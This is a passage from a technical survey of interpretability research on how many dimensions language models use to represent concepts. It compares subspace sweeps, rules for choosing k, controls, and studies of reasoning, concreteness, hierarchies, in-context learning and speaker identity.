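1. Split the texts into three sets: one for finding the subspace, one for training a classifier or regression, and one for scoring.
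2. Estimate the directions from the first set.
3. Put the directions in order.
4. Keep the first k directions and project the texts of the other two sets onto them.
5. If the score needs a classifier or regression, train it on the second set. Compute the score on the third set.
6. Raise k and return to step 4, or to step 2 if the estimator finds new directions for each k.
7. Repeat with other splits to see how much the curve varies.

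Naowarat and colleagues use this kind of three-way split. Scoring on unseen texts is essential because activations have so many dimensions. With fewer texts than dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any groups, even if the texts within each group have nothing in common. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) excluded two scientific topics with fewer than 4,000 abstracts each.

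Centroids have a similar problem. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 324 activations to 18 groups of 18, and each activation is pure noise, with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1. Each activation contributes to its own group's centroid, so it lies √(4,096/18) ≈ 15 units along that centroid's direction. It lies near 0 along any other centroid's direction, with a spread of about 1. The groups therefore look perfectly separate, but the separation disappears for new texts. The effect is smaller in real activations because their coordinates are correlated. Yuan and Su computed their centroids from all 324 texts in TriForm, so they had no unseen texts to score in their sweep.

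### Three ways to order the directions

The shape of the curve depends on which directions come first. The three simplest rules rank them by overall variance, by variance between centroids, or by usefulness for a prediction. They can give three different orders for the same data. To the diagonal and the direction across it, add a third direction, text length, in which the texts vary widely but the three topics have the same mean. Accuracy here means the share of texts whose topic a classifier can identify from that direction alone, assuming normal scatter:

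| Direction | Overall variance | Variance between centroids | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 28 | 12 | 60% |
| Across | 5 | 4 | 66% |
| Text length | 50 | 0 | 33% |

Ranking directions by overall variance puts text length first, so accuracy would start at chance and rise only after the sweep had added more dimensions. Ranking by variance between centroids puts the diagonal first, while ranking by accuracy puts the direction across the diagonal first.

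Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found a similar separation between variance and usefulness in real models. They compared transformers, which use attention to relate each token to earlier ones, with state-space models, which compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state. Across about 500,000 token representations, a single principal component dominated the variance in the transformers, whereas the variance in the state-space models was spread much more evenly. A variance-based count of dimensions would therefore differ greatly between the two kinds of model.

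They then tested how many dimensions a classifier needs to identify facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. They wrote the classifier's weight matrix as W = AB, where A maps the activation to r numbers and B maps those numbers to the possible answers. Training chooses the r directions for the task, so this method orders directions by usefulness, although the directions for r = 5 need not include those for r = 4. At equal r, the two kinds of model reached similar accuracy in every layer. Keeping only the top k principal components, or removing them, also affected both kinds to a similar degree. The dominant component of the transformers therefore does not hold a disproportionate share of this factual information and would be a poor first direction for a concept sweep.

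Reduced-rank regression orders directions by how useful they are for predicting several quantities at once. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used it with language model activations to predict brain recordings of people listening to speech. They first fitted an ordinary regularised regression from the word activations X to the brain responses, which gives weights W and predictions XW. They then used an SVD of the predictions to find the k patterns across recording sites that account for most of the predicted activity. Multiplying W by these patterns gives k directions in activation space. For each k, they projected the activations onto these directions, fitted a new regression, and scored it on held-out recordings.

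Prediction plateaued at tens of dimensions, with a mean of 20 in recordings from nine people who heard a podcast. When dimensions were ordered by overall variance, prediction needed hundreds to reach the same level. This difference is strong evidence that the position of a plateau depends on the ordering, because the activations, recordings and refitting were the same. It is less clear what limits the number to tens. Paris and Finn note that the recordings may contain little signal, or that the models may lack part of what the brain represents.

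### Rules for choosing k

Researchers usually reduce the curve from a sweep to one number by applying one of several rules to the spectrum or the score. In a made-up example, a concept has eleven values, and its ten components hold 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2% of the variance between centroids.

An elbow rule looks for the point where the curve bends most. One version draws a straight line from the first point to the last and picks the point furthest from it. A fixed-share rule keeps enough components to reach a chosen percentage of the variance. The permutation test of Kumar and colleagues shuffles the labels 1,000 times, computes the spectrum each time, and keeps the leading components until one fails to exceed the 99th percentile of its shuffled counterparts. Each component therefore has its own threshold, which might fall from 7.0% of the original variance for the first component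 to 4.8% for the sixth and 4.5% for the seventh. Effective rank needs no threshold. RankMe, the version that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use, divides each singular value by the sum of them all and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares. The participation ratio from the previous section has a similar purpose.

| Rule | k |
|---|---|
| Elbow of the variances | 3 |
| Elbow of the cumulative variance | 4 |
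| Participation ratio | 4.4 |
| 80% of the variance | 5 |
| Permutation test | 6 |
| 90% of the variance | 7 |
| 95% of the variance | 8 |
| RankMe | 8.9 |

The same spectrum supports any dimension from 3 to 9. The elbow moves when the researcher plots cumulative instead of individual variances. The permutation test also depends on the amount of data, because it counts the components distinguishable from noise in that data. Doubling the texts per value would roughly halve the noise in the centroids, and therefore the shuffled percentiles, so the test would then keep at least eight components.

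Rules based on a score have similar problems. Paris and Finn define saturation as the smallest k at which their performance curves reach 99% of their maximum. They track several percentiles of the recording sites separately, so that the best sites alone do not determine the result. The advantage of reduced-rank regression over PCA held at every threshold they tried but grew as the threshold rose. They also exclude curves whose correlation never exceeds 0.005. If these curves are kept, the saturation point for some layers rises by about 1,000 dimensions.

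Yuan and Su chose k = 10 from the elbow of their sweep, but the result depends on the selection rule. Applying a 99% rule to their published scores gives k = 14 for all five models, the first value in their table that qualifies. A 95% rule gives k = 5 for one model and k = 8 for the other four.

Singular values and task accuracy can also suggest different dimensions for a subspace. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) uses the attention weights of Llama-2-7b to build a transformation that brings out a word's meaning. Its singular values suggest that it uses every dimension, but setting all except the largest to zero did not reduce accuracy on word analogies.

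### Controls

A high score at some k means little without a comparison at the same k. Researchers use three main controls, each addressing a different problem.

Random subspaces show how well arbitrary directions would do. In BERT, random directions gave a retention of 60.3% for gender, barely above the 53.5% from guessing, but 53.4% for profession, where guessing gives 30.0%. After further training on professions, a random subspace retained 84.1%, the same as the full activation, so high retention was no evidence that an estimator had found anything specific. Random directions are a weak control for scores that depend on variance, because ten of them hold on average about 0.2% of the variance in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations (10/4,096). *Beyond Accuracy* therefore also compares its language subspaces with the leading principal components of all activations, which are found without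 labels.

Shuffling the labels shows how much structure the estimator creates, but only if the researcher re-estimates the subspace after each shuffle. Kumar and colleagues recompute the centroids every time. Yuan and Su shuffle the labels in the target table and leave the activations unchanged. Their method is a reasonable test of the full space, but if the subspace were fitted to the true labels, it would miss the separation that fitting can create from noise.

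Such a test is also easy to pass. Kumar and colleagues applied it to 1,465 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, and at least one component passed in all but 20. But between 78 and 91% of concept pairs had subspaces that overlapped more than random ones, partly because arithmetic links the concepts. For example, the units digits of two factors determine the units digit of their product. A direction that is significant for one label may therefore encode a related label.

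Leaving out some of a concept's values tests whether a subspace generalises beyond the values used to find it. Yuan and Su left out three, six or nine of their 18 kinds of reasoning, estimated the subspace from the rest, and scored the ones left out. In Llama-3.1-8B, the match with the target table fell from 0.41 to 0.37 to 0.31 as more kinds were left out. This is fair evidence that the subspace is not specific to the kinds of reasoning used to find it. But with nine left out, the remaining nine centroids span at most eight dimensions, so k could not have stayed at 10, and the decline may reflect the smaller subspace as well as the missing kinds. Speaker identity in HuBERT generalised much less well. Accuracy at identifying 40 new speakers was 48.9% in a LEACE subspace estimated from 40 others, compared with 79.9% in the full space.

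## The case that a concept takes only a few dimensions

The most direct explanation for why a sweep flattens is that the first few dimensions already hold nearly everything the model encodes about the concept. An activation also carries information about a text's wording, language, format and likely continuation, which could account for most of its thousands of dimensions. Yuan and Su state this view most clearly, calling their subspace for kinds of reasoning "genuinely low-dimensional" and putting its size at about five to ten dimensions, in models whose activations have 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions.

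### The TriForm sweep

Yuan and Su asked whether a model represents the same reasoning the same way in prose, code and mathematical notation. They used 18 kinds of reasoning, covering arithmetic, logic, relations, causation and space. A program wrote each kind in the six forms described earlier. For modus ponens, the English version is a short argument about rain and wet ground, and the mathematical version is P → Q, P ⊢ Q. Each kind has three instances with different numbers, entities or configurations, which gives 18 × 6 × 3 = 324 texts.

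They ran the texts through five base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. At every layer they recorded the last token's activation, computed the 18 centroids and applied centroid PCA. They then projected the texts onto the first k components and took the rank correlation between the distances and the target table of zeros and ones. The table gives this score, the concept RSA, at each model's best layer. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the gain in concept RSA per dimension added since the row above, averaged over the five models.

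| k | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gain per added dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.271 | 0.265 | – |
| 3 | 0.261 | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.0323 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.341 | 0.356 | 0.351 | 0.354 | 0.0115 |
| 8 | 0.310 | 0.354 | 0.365 | 0.364 | 0.366 | 0.0044 |
| 10 | 0.317 | 0.357 | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.368 | 0.0016 |
| 14 | 0.321 | 0.361 | 0.371 | 0.369 | 0.372 | 0.0010 |
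| 17 | 0.323 | 0.363 | 0.373 | 0.371 | 0.374 | 0.0007 |

The first component alone reaches 61 to 73% of the score at k = 17, and the first five reach 90 to 95%. Each dimension after the tenth adds, on average, about a fortieth as much as the second or third. The pattern is similar in all five models, although GPT-2 XL, the oldest and smallest, approaches its final score more slowly.

The first ten components explain 85 to 87% of the variance between centroids, compared with 59% if all 17 were equal. The last seven explain about 2% each on average, and together they raise concept RSA by only 0.005 or 0.006.

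Yuan and Su also compared the ten-dimensional subspace with the full activation. The target table for form RSA has 0 for two texts in the same form and 1 for any other pair. Accuracy is the share of texts whose kind of reasoning is correctly identified by a classifier trained on texts in a different form. Guessing gives 5.6%.

| Model | Concept RSA, full | Concept RSA, k = 10 | Form RSA, full | Form RSA, k = 10 | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, k = 10 |
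|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.100 | 0.317 | 0.430 | 0.118 | 32.7% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.126 | 0.357 | 0.501 | 0.056 | 52.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.150 | 0.367 | 0.485 | 0.009 | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 0.366 | 0.529 | 0.008 | 60.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 0.368 | 0.525 | 0.015 | 53.9% | 71.9% |

In the full space, texts lie close together mainly because they share a form. In the subspace, form has almost no influence on distance except in GPT-2 XL, and the kind of reasoning has two to three times as much influence as in the full space. The paper also reports that the subspace works for kinds of reasoning not used to estimate it, that it is similar across models, and that it affects a model's output.

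*Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) finds a comparable subspace by a different method. It pairs natural-language proofs with symbolic versions, keeps the principal components that hold 98% of the variance in each set, and then uses CCA to find the directions in which the two versions correlate best.

### Why discarding dimensions can raise a score

It may seem odd that a model's activations match the target better after losing more than 99% of their dimensions. The reason is that a distance adds up differences of every kind. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, one for the kind of reasoning and one for the form, and take four texts:

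| Text | Reasoning coordinate | Form coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens in English | 0 | 0 |
| Modus ponens in Python | 0 | 6 |
| Common divisor in English | 2 | 0 |
| Common divisor in Python | 2 | 6 |

Two texts are 6 apart if they differ only in form, 2 apart if they differ only in reasoning, and 6.3 apart if they differ in both. The rank correlation of these distances with the target table is exactly 0, even though the first coordinate identifies the reasoning perfectly. Without the form coordinate, texts are 0 apart if they have the same reasoning and 2 apart if they don't, and the correlation is 1.

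Centroid PCA finds the right coordinate because the design is balanced. Averaging each kind of reasoning over both forms gives the centroids (0, 3) and (2, 3), which differ only in the first coordinate. In TriForm, every kind of reasoning likewise appears equally often in every form, so any constant effect of form cancels out. Yuan and Su confirmed the separation by computing five components from the centroids of the six forms instead. These components gave a form RSA of about 0.63 and a concept RSA of about zero.

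Older work comparing networks with people found similar gains. *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings* (2023) removed features from word vectors and predicted human similarity judgments better in all eight datasets, on words not used to choose the features. In *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks* (2020), a reduction trained on human judgments of animal pictures explained 64% of the variance in those judgments, compared with 58% for the raw activations. Plain PCA, which keeps the directions with the most variance in the activations, explained 47%, so variance was again a poor guide to which directions are useful. The trained reduction's accuracy improved little beyond 10 to 20 dimensions.

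The gain in TriForm is good evidence that reasoning and form occupy largely separate directions. It is weaker evidence of how many directions reasoning needs, because all of the improvement comes from discarding dimensions outside the span of the 18 centroids. In Llama-3.1-8B, concept RSA rises from 0.165 in the full space to 0.374 in the 17 dimensions of that span. Reducing the 17 dimensions to ten lowers concept RSA slightly, to 0.368. The evidence for five to ten dimensions is therefore the small size of that loss.

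### One direction for concreteness

*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* makes the stronger claim that one direction is enough for a simpler concept, concreteness. A concrete noun names something people can perceive, and figurative use makes it less concrete. For example, "roof" is more concrete in "the storm damaged the roof" than in "the policy put a roof on salaries."

The researchers gave each model sentences from Wikipedia, asked it to rate how concrete a noun was on a scale from 1 to 5, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt. At each layer, they subtracted the mean activation for nouns that people rate as abstract from the mean for nouns that people rate as concrete. They then took an SVD of the differences from all layers to get a ranked list of directions. They tested these directions on 500 nouns, each in one literal and one figurative sentence written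 by GPT-5.1. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen literal use scores higher than a randomly chosen figurative one, so 0.5 is chance. A single direction gave an AUROC of about 0.90 from the middle layers onward in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Using two, three or four directions lowered the AUROC in the middle and later layers. The researchers conclude that further directions dilute the signal. However, their scoring method averages the k coordinates into one number, which could cause the drop by itself. Suppose the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.90 and the others are noise with the same spread. If the scatter is normal, the average scores 0.82 at k = 2 and 0.74 at k = 4. A classifier that could weight the coordinates would give the noise zero weight and stay at 0.90. Even an informative second direction could lower the average, because the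 sign of an SVD direction is arbitrary and the two coordinates could cancel. The drop is therefore weak evidence that concreteness has only one dimension.

A comparison with the full activation is more convincing. The researchers applied the Wikipedia direction to six datasets of figurative language without retraining it. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 on idioms and metaphors, while classifiers trained separately on each dataset with all 4,096 dimensions reached 0.95 to 0.99. On the two datasets of metonymy, in which a word stands for something related to it, the direction scored 0.60 and 0.86, and the full classifiers scored 0.63 and 0.96. The direction's advantage over chance was 92 to 96% of the full classifiers' advantage on idioms and metaphors, and 77 to 81% on metonymy. The direction and the classifiers used different layers, so not all of the gap is due to the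 number of dimensions.

The direction also affects what the models write. When the models rewrote 100 figurative sentences with the direction added to their activations, human judges rated 67 to 75 of the results as literal, compared with 39 to 52 without it. Steering the opposite way made only 9 to 15 of 100 literal sentences figurative, compared with none without steering. The paper cautions that the direction may also encode properties that merely correlate with concreteness.

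### Many concepts in a few shared dimensions

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people's ratings of words on scales such as soft–hard or kind–cruel largely reduce to three dimensions: how good, how powerful and how active something is. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, 2025) looked for the same structure in embedding matrices, which hold the fixed vector each token has before the first layer. They built a direction for each of 28 scales by averaging the differences between the two words in each of ten antonym pairs, then measured how closely 301 words aligned with each direction. These alignments correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7.

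Three principal components explained 40 to 55% of the variance across the 28 scales, compared with the 11% expected if the scales were unrelated. The first component separated good from bad and the third roughly separated active from calm, as in the human ratings, but the second was closer to vibrancy than to power. The main results come from Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

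Here "low-dimensional" describes a family of concepts. Each scale is a single direction by construction, and the result is about how much the 28 directions overlap. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the overlap reflects meaning. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so the models had more than enough dimensions to keep the scales nearly perpendicular. When they whitened the embeddings, which removes much of the overlap, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. The overlap also affects the models' answers. Moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" made a model more likely to call winter kind, and such side effects were larger between scales that overlapped more. This is good evidence that the shared dimensions matter, but about half the variance lies outside the first three.

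Personality traits are more concentrated. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analysed the representations of 385 traits in a space of 3,584 dimensions and found 37% of the variance on the first component and 22% on the second. These two components match the intellectual and social axes that psychologists derived from human judgments in 1968.

Word analogies need far more dimensions than the five to ten in TriForm. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* builds a transformation by combining the weights of 80 attention heads that copy a word's meaning instead of its exact spelling. After this transformation, nearest-neighbour accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing was 80%, compared with 47% for the original activations. Accuracy held when the researchers kept only the 256 largest of the transformation's 4,096 singular values,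 which supports the general idea that meaning occupies a small part of the space. The transformation may need more dimensions than TriForm because it has to tell many individual words apart, while TriForm has only 18 centroids.

### Predictions of the view

If models represent reasoning in five to ten dimensions, that number should not depend on the details of the experiment. With 100 kinds of reasoning, the centroids could span 99 dimensions, but the curve should still flatten between five and ten, as it should with naturally written texts and in larger models. Yuan and Su used generated texts and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they say it is unknown whether the number of dimensions grows in models of 70 billion or more. Results for other concepts partly test whether the number holds more generally.

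Emotions allow a test with many more values. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in six Gemma 2 models from short stories about each emotion. The vectors could span 170 dimensions, but their participation ratio was only 6.9 to 8.4. The six emotion vectors in Qwen3-VL discussed earlier have a participation ratio of 3.9, so the Gemma 2 set has 28 times as many emotions but only about twice the effective dimension. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it favours the low-dimensional view. However, the participation ratio gives little weight to small components, and these vectors have many. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the first three components in the largest base model hold 26.7, 13.4 and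 11.6% of the variance, which leaves 48% for the other 167.

Hollowell had predicted that the first component's share of the variance in the same emotion vectors would rise slightly with model size. Instead, it fell from 31.6% in the base model with 2 billion parameters to 29.8% at 9 billion and 26.7% at 27 billion. The participation ratio, a measure of the number of effective dimensions, rose from 6.9 to 7.3 and 8.4, growing by about a fifth while the model grew more than tenfold. An estimate of local dimension, based on each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours, stayed near 4.3. Size may not be the only cause of these changes, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and the largest from scratch. The participation ratios also have no error estimates.

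The characters a model can play, such as a jester or an editor, fit the prediction less well. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer questions in 275 roles and analysed between 377 and 463 vectors per model. They needed between 4 and 19 components to explain 70% of the variance, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists 4 for Gemma 2 27B, 8 for Qwen 3 32B and 19 for Llama 3.3 70B. These numbers are all small compared with the number of vectors, but they differ almost fivefold under the same procedure, so no single k describes this concept in every model. The number rises with model size, but the models come from different developers, so this is not clear evidence that size causes the increase.

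*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models, such as Llama-3.1 70B, needed more dimensions than smaller ones to hold 95% of the variance within a layer. But by a permutation test, they had fewer significant dimensions shared across layers than the smaller models did.

The best evidence for the prediction about other data comes from concreteness, where a direction estimated on Wikipedia worked almost as well as full classifiers on four idiom and metaphor datasets. That result shows that a direction can transfer, but it doesn't test whether a sweep over k on new data would flatten at the same value.

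## The case that concepts extend far beyond a few dimensions

Because TriForm covers only 18 kinds of reasoning, Yuan and Su could not have found a subspace of more than 17 dimensions, whatever the models contain. Researchers who used more values or a stricter criterion have reported 45 to 92 dimensions for tasks that a model picks up from examples, 128 to 256 for hierarchies of concepts, and several hundred for speaker identity in a speech model. On this view, the score plateaus because it is too coarse to detect further dimensions, and the concept extends well beyond those it detects.

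### Hierarchies of concepts

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied how models represent chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, using data on locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of each hierarchy, they approximated the model's computation with a linear map from the activation of an item ("Osaka") at one layer to the activation of its parent ("Japan") at a later layer. They then ran the map backwards, using only its k strongest directions, and averaged the results to get one vector per parent in the items' layer.

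They scored these vectors on accuracy and causality. Accuracy is the share of items whose activation has its largest inner product with the correct parent's vector. Causality is the share of items for which subtracting the true parent's vector and adding another parent's vector makes the model prefer that other parent. Both scores peaked at roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. The best settings were k = 128 for Llama-3.2-3B, 160 for Llama-3.1-8B, 192 for Qwen3-8B and 256 for Qwen3-14B, which is 4 to 5% of the hidden size in each case.

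The researchers tested the maps on branches they had not used to fit them. For locations, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa, so the k directions had to work for new parents. The subspaces also differed between domains. A map fitted on one domain often identified parents in another but usually failed to change the model's predictions there. Hierarchy in general would therefore take more dimensions than hierarchy in any one domain. If the five domains did not overlap, they would fill 5 × 160 = 800 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, about a fifth of its hidden size. The subspaces partly overlap, so the true total is lower.

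However, the peak is only a rough estimate of the number of concept dimensions. Parent vectors can't span more dimensions than there are parents, whatever the rank k of the map. The people in the Llama-3.1-8B data fall under 33 occupations, for example, so the occupation vectors span at most 33 dimensions. Running a map backwards also divides by its singular values, which amplifies noise in the weakest directions, and this noise could be why the scores fall after the peak. The result is fair evidence that placing many kinds of items under their parents takes well over a hundred directions, but weak evidence that any single level of a hierarchy does.

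### Tasks that a model learns from examples

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of one relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. They used 34 relations and recorded the last token's activation at layer 30. They computed the covariance between these activations and the vectors the model uses to score the correct answers. They used an SVD of this covariance to rank the directions, then kept the fewest top directions whose squared singular values add up to at least 98% of the total.

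The main experiment gave 73 dimensions out of 4,096. Varying the number of examples per prompt gave 68 to 74. Enlarging the set of prompts used for estimation lowered the count from 69 to 61 or 62, probably because more data suppresses noisy directions. Tang and colleagues summarise the range as 60 to 70 and warn that there may be no single true rank, because the number depends on the estimator and the threshold. Qwen2.5-7B needed 45 dimensions under the same rule.

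The subspace was tested by patching. Each query was run with good examples and again in a baseline condition without usable ones, and then part of the activation from the first run was copied into the second. Accuracy with good examples was 66.0%.

| Part copied | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside it | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
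| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

Copying the subspace part of the activations from a prompt about a different relation made the model follow that relation in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with one estimated from an unrelated task. This is good evidence that the model uses information in the 73 dimensions, but it does not establish that the model needs all of them.

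Another experiment suggests that the task's representation extends beyond even this subspace. Tang and colleagues took the change in activation caused by the examples and added only the part outside the subspace to a run without examples. As the number of examples rose from one to twelve, accuracy rose from 39% to 58% with the outside part and from 51% to 66% with the inside part. They suggest that the outside directions carry auxiliary information, such as details about the item in the query. This result is hard to reconcile with the zero recovery in the table, because the two interventions are very similar.

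The centroids of 34 relations span at most 33 dimensions, so at least 40 of the 73 must carry something other than the relation, most likely differences between answers within a relation. In a second task, the model had to infer from examples whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. This concept has two values, so its centroids give a single direction, but the 98% rule selected 92 dimensions, most of which probably track the translated words. Swapping all 92 changed the output language in about 66% of cases, compared with 72% for swapping the whole activation.

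### Speaker identity in a speech model

Naowarat and colleagues ran the longest sweep, raising k to 700 for speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model with a hidden size of 768. Their results are relevant to language models only by analogy. They used LEACE to estimate speaker subspaces from activations for short frames of recorded audiobooks. They always tested on the same 40 speakers but changed the speakers used to find the subspace.

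When they estimated a 40-dimensional subspace from the 40 test speakers themselves, all four measures were close to ideal. With 40 different speakers, retention fell to 48.9% and leakage was 54.4%. They then used 1,172 other speakers and raised k. In the table, all values are percentages, and purity and interference refer to phones, the individual sounds of speech.

| k | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
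|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| Ideal | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |

Retention also plateaus here, reaching 92% of its highest possible value at k = 200 and gaining less than two percentage points with each further hundred dimensions. But leakage at k = 200 is still 15.4%, almost six times chance. A researcher looking only at retention might stop there and miss speaker information that continues for hundreds of dimensions.

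Any subspace retains more as it grows towards the full 768 dimensions, so the rise in retention alone proves little. The leakage figures are more convincing. The speaker can be identified 3.7% of the time from the 68 dimensions left over at k = 700, compared with 7.5% from 40 random dimensions. LEACE's ordering therefore puts speaker information ahead of other information.

The improvement comes with a loss of specificity. At k = 500, a classifier can identify phones with about 70% accuracy inside the "speaker" subspace, so although speaker identity can be said to extend over 500 dimensions, those dimensions are not specific to it.

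### Redundancy

Naowarat and colleagues give redundancy as one reason a concept can extend beyond the subspace a method finds. At k = 500, phones can be identified both inside the speaker subspace and, with about 83% accuracy, in the 268 dimensions outside it. They also warn that studies of a concept's geometry have mostly used estimators that favour high retention. If several subspaces carry the concept, conclusions about the shape of one may not hold for the others.

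Redundancy does not always add dimensions, though. Suppose a model stores the grammatical number of a verb in four coordinates. In each, the centroid is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, with independent noise of variance 1. One coordinate classifies 84% of verbs correctly, and all four together classify 98%. The two centroids differ only along the direction in which all four coordinates increase equally, so centroid PCA finds one dimension. Projecting onto that dimension combines the four weak signals and also gives 98% accuracy. The three dimensions orthogonal to it contain only noise.

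The copies add dimensions if the model uses them in different contexts. Suppose the first coordinate encodes grammatical number in short sentences and the second encodes it in long ones. Centroids computed from all sentences differ along only one direction, the sum of the two coordinates. The difference between the coordinates also separates singular from plural, but with opposite signs in short and long sentences, so the separation cancels in the average. A sweep over k using these centroids would be flat from k = 1, even though the concept uses two dimensions.

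BERT's redundant encoding of gender looks more like the first case, because a classifier can recover little about gender after LEACE removes a single direction. The redundancy is therefore weak evidence that the concept is high-dimensional.

### Concepts whose values are never all sampled

The speaker results support a different mechanism, in which a subspace estimated from a sample of values contains only the directions in which those values differ, so it may miss directions that distinguish new values. Forty dimensions were enough for 40 known speakers but not for 40 unseen ones. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same problem for any concept with an open-ended set of values, such as faces or the world's languages.

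Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* that the minimum dimension needed to meet three conditions grows with the logarithm of the number of languages. Concepts must have the same order of similarity in every language, a word must lie closer to its translations than to any other concept, and no two points may be closer than a fixed limit. Any fixed k therefore eventually becomes too small as languages are added, though the required dimension grows very slowly.

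Their construction takes the coordinates of a concept and adds a few that mark the language. They show that 7,000 language markers fit in 30 dimensions with all cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99. The markers all have the same value in one coordinate, which accounts for 94.5% of their squared length, and point in random directions in the other 29. A random pair falls outside the similarity range with a probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, so the expected number of such pairs among all 24.5 million is 0.82. Because this is below one, at least one arrangement has none. By the same calculation, 70,000 languages would need only about eight more dimensions.

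An open-ended set of values therefore does not by itself require hundreds of dimensions. However, the proof shows what is possible, not what trained models do. It assumes that all languages share the same concepts and treats each word in each language as a single point. Real activations scatter around their centroids, so markers packed this closely could overlap. Speakers may also differ in many independent ways, which would require more dimensions than arbitrary labels do.

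### Concepts that need several dimensions together

Some concepts need more than one dimension even when they have only a small, fixed set of values. In the circle of weekdays that Yao and colleagues describe, neither dimension is a simpler concept by itself. For example, Tuesday and Sunday project to the same point on the axis through Monday and the centre. If the days are evenly spaced, both dimensions have the same variance, so the choice of first principal component is arbitrary and the result at k = 1 means little.

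A ring of concepts, such as the days of the week, can extend beyond two dimensions. Suppose, as a constructed example, that each day's centroid has an inner product of 1 with itself, and that the inner product halves with each day of separation, counting the short way round the week. After centring, the six principal components form three pairs of equal variance, which hold 60.6, 22.7 and 16.7% of the total. The first pair places the days on a circle in their usual order. Following the days in order goes round the circle twice in the second pair and three times in the third.

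The circle alone puts all the distances in the correct order, so rank-based RSA gives a perfect score at k = 2, even though the other four dimensions hold 39% of the variance. CKA with the full set is 0.91 at k = 2. The example counts against treating each concept as one direction, but with only seven values it cannot show more than six dimensions.

### How far the numbers can be reconciled

Defenders of the low-dimensional view can reply that these studies count different things. Tang et al. and Sakata et al. both describe their subspaces as low-dimensional because they compare them with the hidden size rather than with TriForm's five to ten dimensions.

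| Concept | Values | Criterion | Dimensions | Share of hidden size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of reasoning, five models | 18 | Flattening of concept RSA | 5–10 | 0.1–0.6% |
| Relation, Llama-3-8B | 34 | 98% of squared singular values | 61–74 | 1.5–1.8% |
| Output language, Llama-3-8B | 2 | 98% of squared singular values | 92 | 2.2% |
| Parent in a hierarchy, four models | 3–169 per level | Best accuracy and causality | 128–256 | 4–5% |
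| Speaker, HuBERT | 1,172 | Leakage close to guessing | 700 | 91% |

The criterion for counting dimensions explains part of the gap. In TriForm, the last seven of the 17 components each hold about 2% of the variance between centroids, so a 98% rule would keep nearly all 17. Small components also strongly affect the count at high thresholds. If the squared singular values fell as 1/i², the count would be 6 dimensions at a 90% threshold, 12 at 95% and 30 at 98%.

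The number of values a concept can take affects its dimension count but does not determine it. Output language has only two values, yet it has the second-largest count of the three language-model rows outside TriForm, because the estimator also picked up the translated words. Conversely, the 171 emotions in Gemma 2 have a participation ratio of only about 7 to 8.

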